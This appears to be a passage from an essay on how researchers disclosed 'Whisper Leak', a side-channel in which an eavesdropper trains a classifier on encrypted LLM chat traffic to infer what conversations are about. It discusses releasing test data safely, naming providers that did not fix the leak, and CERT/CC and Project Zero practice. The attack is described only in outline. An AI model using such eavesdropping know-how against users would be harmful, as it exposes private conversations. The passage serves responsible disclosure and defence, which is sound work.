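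The collected traffic contains only the researchers' own chats, but an eavesdropper could use it to train a classifier and run it on old recordings. The traffic becomes more useful for this as providers retire the models that produced it, because the eavesdropper can no longer collect new traffic from them. Researchers can let others check their statistics without releasing the traffic by publishing the classifier's score for every test chat and whether that chat was a target. Others could use this list to count the false alarms at each level of recall, but not to train a classifier.

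### Naming the companies that did nothing

McDonald and Bar Or named the four companies that fixed Whisper Leak but not those that declined or never answered. They also listed the host of every model they tested, and seven of the 11 hosts are not among the four companies: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Some of these seven may have made changes without being credited, and some may have refused for good reasons, so readers can't tell which of them ignored the problem.

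Withholding part of the information protects users very little. An eavesdropper can already see from the results which services leak most. Microsoft advises customers to prefer providers with a fix, but customers have only a list of four that have one and no way to judge the rest.

There are fair reasons to be cautious about naming companies. A bare list of those that "declined" would put Amazon, if it did decline, beside a company whose chats were far easier to classify. Companies might also speak less openly to researchers who could quote them. Microsoft also competes with several of these companies, so customers could have mistaken a list of their failures for marketing. McDonald and Bar Or don't say whether any of these reasons influenced them.

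Better wording would deal with most of these problems. CERT/CC tells vendors about its plans before it publishes, and posts their statements even when they disagree with its assessment. A researcher could do the same, giving each company two weeks to supply a sentence or two and printing it beside the company's test results. If a company never answered, the researcher would list the dates of the messages and note that no reply came. Weiss and colleagues did something close to this in 2024, when they named the four companies that had not responded in six weeks.

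Researchers could also name the companies before publication. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it, giving the vendor, the product and the deadline but no technical details (Willis, 2025). This is riskier for a traffic leak, because an expert who learned that a dozen chat providers had received the same report would know roughly where to look. Naming the companies on the publication date avoids that risk. Each entry in the list of companies needs a date, and the researchers should correct the list when a company adds a fix.
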